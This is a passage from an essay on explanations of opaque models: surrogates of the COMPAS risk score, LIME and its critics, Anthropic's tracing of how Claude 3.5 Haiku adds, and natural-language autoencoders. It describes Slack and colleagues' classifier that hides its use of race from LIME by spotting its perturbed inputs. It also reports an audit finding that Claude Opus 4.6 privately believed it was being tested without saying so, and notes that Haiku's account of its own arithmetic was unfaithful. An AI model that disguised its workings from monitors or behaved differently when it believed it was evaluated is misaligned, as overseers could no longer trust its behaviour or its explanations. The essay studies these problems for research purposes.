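Many American courts use a computer program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to the scores of thousands of defendants in Florida, and reported that black defendants got higher scores than comparable white ones. Critics replied that such a model could match the scores closely and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces them. Schelling's board raised a similar problem about cities, but COMPAS is itself a model, and its maker could settle much of the dispute by publishing it.

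### What ProPublica's regression found

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives each of them a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote a formula for the violence score from the company's guide for practitioners:

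(age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w).

Each w is a weight. The weights may all differ, and the company has not published them. The last three terms are subscales, which combine 26 of the 137 items the questionnaire yields. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, however, says the risk assessment uses six inputs and describes most of the other items as information about defendants' needs. COMPAS is unusual for an opaque model because its formula may be simple enough for anyone to follow, though outsiders cannot see it.

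ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. If p is the probability that a defendant's score is medium or high, the fitted equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior crimes) + …

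The remaining terms cover other racial groups, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior crimes and no later ones, the total is −1.526, which gives a probability of 17.9 per cent. For a black man who is otherwise the same, it is −1.049, which gives 25.9 per cent. That is 45 per cent higher, the figure ProPublica reported. The relative difference is smaller if both men have five prior crimes, when the probabilities are about 45 and 57 per cent and the black man's is 26 per cent higher.

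The regression can describe the scores correctly whatever goes on inside COMPAS. But people also read it as an account of what COMPAS relies on, which makes it a surrogate for COMPAS. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the open question is whether it relies on things correlated with race, such as the answers about work and education.

### The role of age

Rudin and colleagues object that the regression used the wrong functional form for age, so its estimate of the role of race may be wrong. They could not run COMPAS, so they worked from the scores. They assumed that a score is a sum of separate terms, and that only the two age terms can lower it. At any given age, the lowest raw score should then belong to someone with no criminal history whose other answers add nothing. Plotting the lowest score at each age should therefore show the effect of age alone.

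The points lie on a curve, whereas the guide's formula, taken literally, would put them on a straight line. Each extra year of age lowers the raw general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. The curve for the violence score bends more sharply, falling about eight times as fast before age 22 as after 48.

This matters for race because the black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than the white ones. If a surrogate captures only part of the effect of age, its race term can pick up some of the rest. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table instead divides age into three bands, but this has a similar drawback because it treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 the same. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone puts those two men 0.74 points apart in raw score, which is more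 than the difference it makes between a man of 20 and a man of 30. So a modified form of the objection still holds, although we cannot tell from it how much of the 0.477 is due to age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from people's criminal records. They used four statistical methods, each with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

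The conclusion is necessarily cautious, because none of the methods predicted the remainder well, and the data lacked all twelve answers about work and education and all ten about drug use. If an accurate surrogate can do without race, COMPAS need not depend on race, but it still might. Likewise, COMPAS might not depend on race even if an accurate surrogate includes it. Rudin and colleagues mention a more informative approach by Fisher and others, who considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race.

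Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe also replied. They called the guide's formula an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), who quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answer that the formula is an equation and that the reply suggests they were right about the curve. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. With arrests, a somewhat clearer link between the scores and criminal history began to appear. Rudin and colleagues' first reconstruction had found little sign of this link, perhaps partly because it used the wrong input.

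One of ProPublica's other findings does not depend on a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, calls ProPublica's statistics faulty and denies that they showed racial bias. Rudin and colleagues add that a score based on age alone would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. These replies concern what counts as bias and do not refute the two percentages, but the percentages do not show how COMPAS arrived at anyone's score.

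### How to make a surrogate

ProPublica had to make do with scores that already existed. Someone who can run the opaque model has more options. A global surrogate imitates the model over its whole range, and the usual procedure is as follows:

1. Collect many inputs, real or invented.
2. Run the opaque model on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model to those outputs, ignoring what happened in the world.
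4. Measure the fidelity on new cases.

If the simple model is a decision tree, the fitting program picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the recorded outputs, such as "Is the person under 25?". It repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches a chosen size. A rule list arranges similar questions as "if … then" statements in a fixed order. Páez describes a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest for predicting diabetes. People correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups of patients with the tree than with a rule list. But trees can be unstable, because a small change in the data can change the first question and therefore everything below it.

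A local surrogate imitates the model only near one case. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain the decision on a person x, LIME makes many altered copies z of that person's data, runs the opaque model f on each, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

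The first part adds up the squared differences between the two models over all the copies. The weight π(z) makes copies close to x count for more. It is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the number of inputs in g small. Normally g is linear, so it gives each input one number that shows how strongly that input raises or lowers the result.

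Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that they had deliberately trained on badly chosen photographs of wolves and huskies. LIME correctly showed that the classifier was using snow in the background to recognise wolves. Any general argument against surrogates has to allow for this success.

A single number per input can still mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) borrows an example from Tim Miller. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings will not change their mind, since it has probably lost one, but hearing that it has two might convince them that it is a fly. To believe that it is a spider, they would need to hear that it has eight legs and no wings. The importance of wings depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs, and a single weight cannot express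 that.

### Ninety-five cases out of a hundred

As with the bank's rule list, a surrogate can also rely on the wrong one of two correlated inputs. A small invented example shows how to detect this. An opaque model labels a defendant high-risk if that person has ever missed a court date, and uses nothing else. People without stable housing miss court dates more often, so the two facts usually go together among 100 defendants:

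| | Has missed court | Has never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing | 40 | 2 |
| Stable housing | 3 | 55 |

An analyst has the model's labels and the housing data but not the court records. The rule "high-risk if housing is unstable" gives the same label as the model for the 40 people in the first cell and the 55 in the last. Its fidelity is 95 per cent, but it bases the label on the wrong input.

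Now suppose someone reverses every defendant's housing answer, leaves the court records unchanged, and reruns both the model and the rule. The model's labels all stay the same, but the rule's labels all change. The two now agree only on the five people they disagreed on before, so the fidelity falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent.

If the analyst had accurate court records, a tree-fitting program would choose them, because they match the labels every time. But if the analyst's copy of those records were wrong for six people, the program would choose housing again, because housing would match 95 labels and the records only 94. Where important inputs are missing, a surrogate uses whatever is correlated with them. Rudin and colleagues make this point about earlier attempts to explain COMPAS, which used only the inputs that ProPublica had collected.

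LIME would do better here, since it changes inputs separately and would find that housing has no effect. But it needs access to the model, which ProPublica lacked, and its altered copies may be unlike any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this mismatch between copies and real people, using the COMPAS data among others. They built a classifier that based its predictions for real defendants on race but switched to a harmless input whenever a case looked like one of LIME's copies, so LIME reported the harmless input.

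### In defence of useful falsehoods

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends surrogates by giving up factivity. He accepts that traditional explanations must be true, but argues that nobody can give one for an opaque machine-learning model. He therefore thinks researchers should aim for understanding, which in his view doesn't require strict truth. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge relies on a false theory, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer can understand why the bridge fell. Similarly, a subway map distorts distances to make the network easier to understand.

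The engineer's case is a good reason not to demand exact truth, but a weaker reason to accept surrogates. Engineers know that relativity makes no noticeable difference to a bridge, while the analyst with the housing rule has no such assurance. Páez partly recognises this, since he requires a surrogate to fit the original well, come with information about its limits and be comprehensible to its users. He may also give up on truth too soon. Tracing a decision through millions of numbers in a neural network may be hopeless, but anyone who can run the network can check whether a different housing answer would have changed the output.

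In his later work, Páez compares the simplest surrogates to toy models like Schelling's, but he denies that they are idealisations of either standard type. Physicists introduce Galilean idealisations to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove them later, but removing the simplifications from a surrogate would only give back the opaque model. Aristotelian idealisations strip away everything except the true causes, and Páez argues that surrogates cannot do this because many different surrogates may fit equally well. He concludes that a surrogate is a tool whose value lies in helping people use and manipulate the original model. A patient might learn from the diabetes tree that lowering cholesterol and smoking less would together improve the outcome predicted for them.

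On this account, whether a surrogate is right depends on facts about the opaque model. The patient can improve the prediction only if the opaque model really responds to cholesterol and smoking. Páez says that there is no known ground truth that surrogates must match, but when several surrogates fit equally well, this shows only that we can't tell from the outputs which is right. In the court example, the housing rule and a noisy copy of the court records fit about equally well, but there is still a definite answer as to which is right.

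Will Fleisher keeps closer to the idea of idealisation. He thinks surrogates can give understanding by revealing causal patterns, much as Potochnik says of idealised models, according to Knoks and Raleigh in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Like the ideal gas law, a LIME model leaves things out, which may help someone see such a pattern. It treats minor inputs as having no effect and ignores large changes that a loan applicant, for example, could never make. On this view, the fact that a LIME model is false is no objection in principle, since many good scientific models are false in the same way.

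Fleisher's defence of a surrogate depends on whether the surrogate has found a real pattern. LIME found one in the snow example but not in Slack's. The surrogate is a linear model in both cases, so its form doesn't show whether the pattern is real. Fleisher's argument therefore answers a general objection to surrogates but doesn't show that any particular one can be trusted.

### Four charges against surrogates

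In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that if an explanation always agreed with an opaque model, we could use the explanation and discard the model. If it doesn't always agree, it is sometimes wrong, and people cannot be sure that it is right in their own case. Rudin would replace opaque models with readable ones in courts and hospitals. The 2020 reply to Northpointe gives, but does not recommend, an example of a readable model that predicts an arrest if the person is a man of 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

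Two replies that a defender of surrogate models can offer have little force for risk scores: that Newton's theory is also wrong somewhere, and that nobody has a readable model that recognises photographs as well as a neural network does. Rudin and colleagues cite several comparisons in which very simple rules predicted reoffending about as well as the most complicated methods. In one of Páez's own examples, Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 decisions about releasing defendants before trial, and found that a rule based on age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests that used 64 inputs. A court that can use such a rule doesn't need a surrogate to explain an opaque score.

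Mittelstadt and colleagues object instead that developers give surrogates to lay people as explanations without saying where the surrogates break down. They accept that surrogates are approximate and think experts can learn a lot from them. Like Páez, they use the example of Newtonian physics, but they make nearly the opposite point, that it works well for everyday engineering because engineers know when to stop using it. Páez replies that resembling scientific models counts in a surrogate's favour. But he too wants surrogates to come with a clear statement of their limits, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them explanations. Both sides would reject a LIME result that didn't indicate how far its neighbourhood extends.

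Boris Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a legal requirement in medicine. They argue that the reasons a surrogate gives are not necessarily the actual reasons for a decision, or causally related to them, and that people come away with "ersatz understanding". The loan experiment described earlier, in which people overrated their grasp of a model, gives this charge some support. But "not necessarily" allows for exceptions. LIME, for example, changes inputs and watches the output, which is an ordinary way to find causes. The objection is stronger against surrogates fitted only to past decisions, like the housing rule. Babic and colleagues want regulators to require reliable performance instead of explanations, but a reliable record would not tell a patient what to change.

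Durán objects that nobody states the formal link that is supposed to connect a surrogate with its target. He compares surrogates to Ptolemy's circles, which give the right positions for the wrong reasons. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a link is missing, and add that an unspecified similarity would be too easy to find, much as Goodman said of similarity in general. Páez accepts that the two models may have no structural likeness. He appeals to purpose instead, arguing that a surrogate represents a model because its developer intends people to use it that way. That purpose identifies the model a surrogate is about, but it doesn't distinguish good surrogates from bad ones, since both can have the same purpose.

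A better reply to Durán would state a testable link between the surrogate and the model. For a defendant who wants to know what to change, the surrogate's output should change in the same way as the model's when we change one input and hold the others fixed. The housing rule fails this test. The link doesn't describe how the model works inside, so it would not satisfy an engineer who wanted to repair the model.

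Knoks and Raleigh agree with the defenders in principle, but they see a difference between surrogates and idealised models in science. A physicist who assumes that molecules have no volume chose that assumption and knows roughly when volume will start to matter. The maker of a surrogate often doesn't know how the opaque model turns inputs into outputs, and so cannot say what the surrogate leaves out or when the omission will matter. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the comparison with idealisation, though it is a matter of degree. A developer who can run the model millions of times can learn far more about what the surrogate misses than a journalist who has only a file of old scores.

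In 2024 Emily Sullivan proposed a way to tell successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that an explanation isn't bad merely because it contains falsehoods, and asks whether a distortion serves the explanation's purpose. The housing rule would pass if the purpose were to estimate how many people the model will label high-risk, since it gives 42 and the model gives 43, but it would fail as advice to a defendant. Sullivan judged that leading methods for rating the importance of inputs fail this test, as do counterfactual explanations, which describe what change would have led to a different decision.

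### Proofs and guarantees

Some of the limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns methods that give each input a share of the credit for an output. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output, and linear if each input's share for a sum of two models is the sum of its shares for the two models separately. SHAP, the method used in the loan experiment, has both properties. LIME in its usual form is not complete, so the theorems do not directly apply to it.

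Two imaginary lending models show the basic idea. Both use only income, which falls into five equally common bands. The table gives each model's chance of approving a loan.

| Income band | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Each model approves 40 per cent of applicants on average and 50 per cent of those in the middle band. Any complete method must therefore report that income adds 10 points for a middle-band applicant under either model. But moving up one band would raise the applicant's chance of approval to 70 per cent with model A and lower it to 30 per cent with model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever the range of possible models is rich enough. Someone who has only the attribution may then predict the effect of a small change no better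 than by guessing.

The models in these proofs can be quite irregular, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores can also fail for very simple functions with a single group of related inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Removing either condition lowers the output by 1, so each seems to deserve a score of 1. But removing both also lowers it by only 1, while the two scores add up to 2. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of inputs instead, which here means giving the pair a single score of 1.

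We can still find out what a model does. Running models A and B on a slightly higher income is enough to tell them apart. The theorems give us reason not to infer the effect of a change from a number that lacks that information.

Other researchers, including Mattioli and colleagues, contrast surrogates with abductive explanations, which give a smallest set of facts that is logically guaranteed to fix the output. For example, the readable rule from the reply to Northpointe predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with five prior offences. His five offences are enough for that prediction whatever his age and sex, and his age and sex are enough whatever his record. Each is a correct abductive explanation, but neither mentions everything that counted against him. If he were told only about his record, he might wrongly think that a clean one would have changed the prediction.

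In the court example, a missed court date is enough to guarantee the high-risk label and unstable housing is not, so this method rules out the analyst's mistake. But it requires access to the model itself and reasoning about every possible input, which quickly becomes difficult for large networks. ProPublica could not have used this method because it did not have access to the COMPAS model.

### Usefulness and faithfulness since 2025

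*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they could improve people's decisions beyond what people manage without them. It reanalyses two experiments in which an AI model helped people classify texts. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot fake hotel reviews. When they had to say whether a text was positive or negative, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people already had. The method would have predicted this before the experiment.

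This gives Páez's appeal to usefulness a definite measure, which it had lacked. But it measures how much an explanation helps with the task, and an explanation can help while being wrong about the model. For example, a list of suspicious phrases might make people better at spotting fake reviews even if the AI model did not use those phrases and its output depended on the length of the review.

The aims of faithfulness and clarity still conflict in 2026. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for a change of paradigm. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), explanations that faithfully report a model's internals can strike users as arbitrary, while those that follow the way people normally explain things are clear and persuasive but may have little to do with what the model did. The paper argues for explanations that avoid both extremes. For a defendant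 with a COMPAS score, though, the second is worse. An explanation that makes no sense will at least prompt questions, whereas a clear but mistaken one may lead the defendant to change something that the score does not depend on.

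## How a language model adds 36 and 59: a familiar account against a model of the internals

A clear but mistaken explanation can also come from the AI model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method schoolchildren learn. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately and then combined them.

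Carrying is about as familiar as any account of addition could be, but it is wrong about how this model reached 95. This is awkward for the familiarity account because carrying also meets Bridgman's condition. He required familiar elements to be ones whose behaviour we can predict, which ruled out angry gods. Carrying gives a definite answer for every pair of numbers, and that answer matches the model's whenever the model adds correctly.

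Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carried the one, and the model learned to produce similar explanations. It learned to add as training adjusted the network's weights until the answers were right.

### Rough size and last digit

The researchers describe the computation in terms of features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that they label by the inputs that set them off. For 36 + 59 they found these main steps:

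1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates one for a sum near 92.
2. Other features respond to the last digits. They activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results together activate features for 95.

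*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a path of medium precision between these two. This way of adding works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 picks out the right one. An estimate of 92, for example, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model doesn't have to carry the ten from 6 + 9, because the estimate already includes it.

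The feature for 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a memorised addition table, so the model's own account correctly included that sum. The same feature is also active in text without a plus sign. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

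There is also a mathematical reason to expect something like these table entries. A feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total passes a cut-off. Suppose that a single feature had to detect every pair of numbers with a sum of 5, directly from the two numbers. Let f be the contribution of the first number and g that of the second. The feature must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

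[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If both totals on the left pass the cut-off, at least one on the right must too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So no feature can detect sums in general in one step, and Ameisen and colleagues see the table entries as the intermediate step. Their argument applies both to the model and to the tool they used to study it, so it doesn't show whether the particular entries come from the model or the tool.

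### How the tracing works

A language model of this kind processes text in many layers. In each layer, attention components move information from one word to another, and a block of artificial neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes the information at each word. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, that has many more units than the MLPs have neurons but uses few of them at a time. These units are the features. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features in each layer, the substitute's estimate of the MLP output in layer n is

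ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ,

where each W is a table of weights. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₙ and the real output, along with a penalty for having many features active. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical word or piece of a word.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study a single prompt, the researchers then proceed as follows:

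1. Run the original model and keep its attention patterns fixed.
2. Add to each estimate whatever it missed, so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
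4. Remove the points and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. Group related features by hand and label them.
6. Change the features' activity in the original model and compare what happens with what the graph implies.

Evidence that the graph is right has to come from the last step, because the second step makes the replacement agree with the original on that prompt whether or not the graph is right. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. This weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept the rest.

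The match is imperfect. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Even 98 fits the labels only loosely, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. A label such as "near 92" evidently stands for a range of sums whose middle and width the researchers know only roughly.

Another of their interventions is clearer evidence against carrying. When they suppressed the feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. A machine that added column by column and lost the result of the last column would have neither the final digit nor the carry, so its answer could fall anywhere from 80 to 98. We should expect a narrow spread if the model still had a separate estimate of the sum's size.

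### How closely the replacement matches the original

Without the corrections for error, the replacement model imitates the original rather poorly. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next word (or piece of a word) matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They excluded easy cases by testing only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLPs' output that it misses, was 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

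They also checked the graphs against interventions. When they used the graphs to rank pairs of features by how strongly one should affect the other, the ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects they measured. But they predicted the effects of a change much better a few layers later than many layers later, because errors build up from layer to layer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also fail in some predictable ways. For example, Haiku was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that a feature marking B as the correct answer led to the output. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because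 that depended on attention patterns, which the method keeps fixed. Anthropic adds that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

Unlike carrying, the graph lets us predict correctly what happens when someone interferes with Haiku's computation. Newton's theory has the same advantage over the improved version of Ptolemy's. If closeness to Haiku's output decided how well a model explains, carrying would explain the sums better than the replacement model does, because carrying gives the right answer every time and needs no corrections.

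A graph can still be wrong about the order of steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method that treats each layer separately finds a path through seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other in turn. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph leaves out those steps.

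### Simplified models on new data

Researchers already had reason to distrust a close match on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman (not the philosopher Michael Friedman), Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained transformers to complete computer code and to handle strings of balanced brackets, in which every bracket has to close in the right order. Then they simplified the networks' internal activity, for example by keeping only its most important dimensions or sorting it into a few clusters. They compared each simplified version with the original on data like the training data and on data that differed from it systematically.

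The simplified versions consistently matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new data. There, a simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded and sometimes did better than the original.

An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose no string in the training data has brackets more than four levels deep. If a network can track ten levels and a simplified version of it can track only four, the two will agree on all these strings and first disagree at the fifth level. If instead the network is limited to four levels and the simplified version follows the general rule for brackets, they will again agree on all the training data, but a researcher who studied the simplified version would credit the network with a rule it does not have. This mistake may be harder to notice, because people expect to find the general rule. Someone who believed that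 Haiku adds by carrying could make the same mistake. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so they would expect Haiku to add twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, but a method based on rough sizes and last digits doesn't guarantee this.

Given this finding, we should claim that an approximation holds only for the kinds of input on which someone has compared it with the original. Physicists can often predict where the ideal gas law will fail because they know what it leaves out, but Friedman and colleagues had to run both models on new data to find where the approximation failed. Their networks were small and built for the purpose, so the results do not show how far a replacement model of Haiku diverges from Haiku on new kinds of input. Ameisen and colleagues hope they have reduced this divergence by training on varied text and imitating every layer instead of only the final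 output. But they accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned mechanisms different from Haiku's.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if an explanation matches a network on every possible input and also matches its internal structure, another explanation may do equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have more than one interpretation. When they instead started with a possible algorithm and looked for it in the network's activity, they found that several algorithms could fit one network, and that one algorithm could fit it in several places.

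A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is enough to show the problem. It has two internal units, and its output is the first unit minus twice the second.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One analyst reports that the network counts the 1s in its input and subtracts two if there are two. The first unit's activity is this count. Another reports that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. The result of the first check is the first unit's activity minus the second's. Each analyst can find every step of their own account in the network's activity.

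These results count against the claim that a model explains its target by being similar to it, even when the similarity is structural. Durán wanted a formal link between a simple model and its target, and matching structure is the most obvious candidate, but both accounts of the small network match its structure. One could reply that the two accounts describe the same computation in different words. That seems right for my example, where they agree about every change one could make to the two units. It may not be right for all the cases that Méloux and colleagues found, since accounts that pick out different parts of a network imply different repairs or removals. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique, and suggest that for practical purposes it may be enough that an explanation lets people predict and control the network.

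Research on addition has produced rival descriptions as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that language models add with something like a clock. On a dial with ten positions, moving 6 places from 0 and then 9 more leads to 5, and other dials give other remainders. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found show essentially the same method at high and low precision. But some of those features, such as one for sums that start with particular digits, fit the dials badly. They also admit that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

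Several explanations fit the evidence, but the model's own account, that it carried the 1, does not. The dial and two-path explanations both separate the last digit from the size of the sum, and neither involves a carry.

### Turning internal activity into text

For years Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the addition study, aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe completely how those parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding the translation of internal activity into text practical to work on. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though the team did not think them reliable enough to be a main defence.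 A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its writing may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Haiku's written account was wrong about how it added two numbers, but a more capable model's account could misdescribe or omit something more important.

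In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire took a more optimistic view of complete accounts, arguing that most neurons in large language models can already be understood one by one. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important advance but denies that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's main job would not by itself show how the neurons work together. In the addition study, the labels on individual features would not have been enough to identify the two paths without the arrows connecting the features.

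The natural language autoencoder is a new tool for describing a language model's internal state in text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one point, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the original ones. Anthropic explains that it uses this indirect measure because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

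The descriptions became more informative during training in each of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

The confirmation was necessary because an accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Suppose the first copy writes "the user is a plumber" whenever the activation indicates a teacher, and the second copy turns "plumber" back into the numbers for a teacher. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description is false. Since both copies begin as ordinary language models, they will probably use most words in the usual way, at least at first. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training does not explicitly reward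 descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* raises a related worry, that a tool for putting activations into words is itself an opaque model, and such models tend to guess when they lack the information.

The reward measures the similarity between two lists of numbers, which supports the description only if the two copies use its words as we do. That is easy to assume because the description is in plain English. A fluent sentence, unlike a page of numbers, can give readers the false sense of understanding that people have about how zips work.

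### Testing a readable text

To test whether the words carry their ordinary meaning, someone can reword the description without changing its meaning and give the new version to the second copy. If the recovered numbers are now far off, the information was in the particular wording and not in what the sentence means to a reader. Another test is to make the description false, for example by changing "teacher" to "plumber". If the recovered numbers are as accurate as before, the original reconstruction was not evidence that the user was a teacher.

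A description that passes may still explain nothing about the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when these can be inferred from the conversation. The activation may encode the user's occupation even though the model would have given anyone the same answer. To find out whether the occupation affected the answer, researchers have to change that part of the activation in the original model and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this in another of their studies. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin, and the graph included a step for Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. After that experiment, the short and familiar sentence "The model was thinking of Texas" is a reasonable explanation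 of why the model answered Austin.

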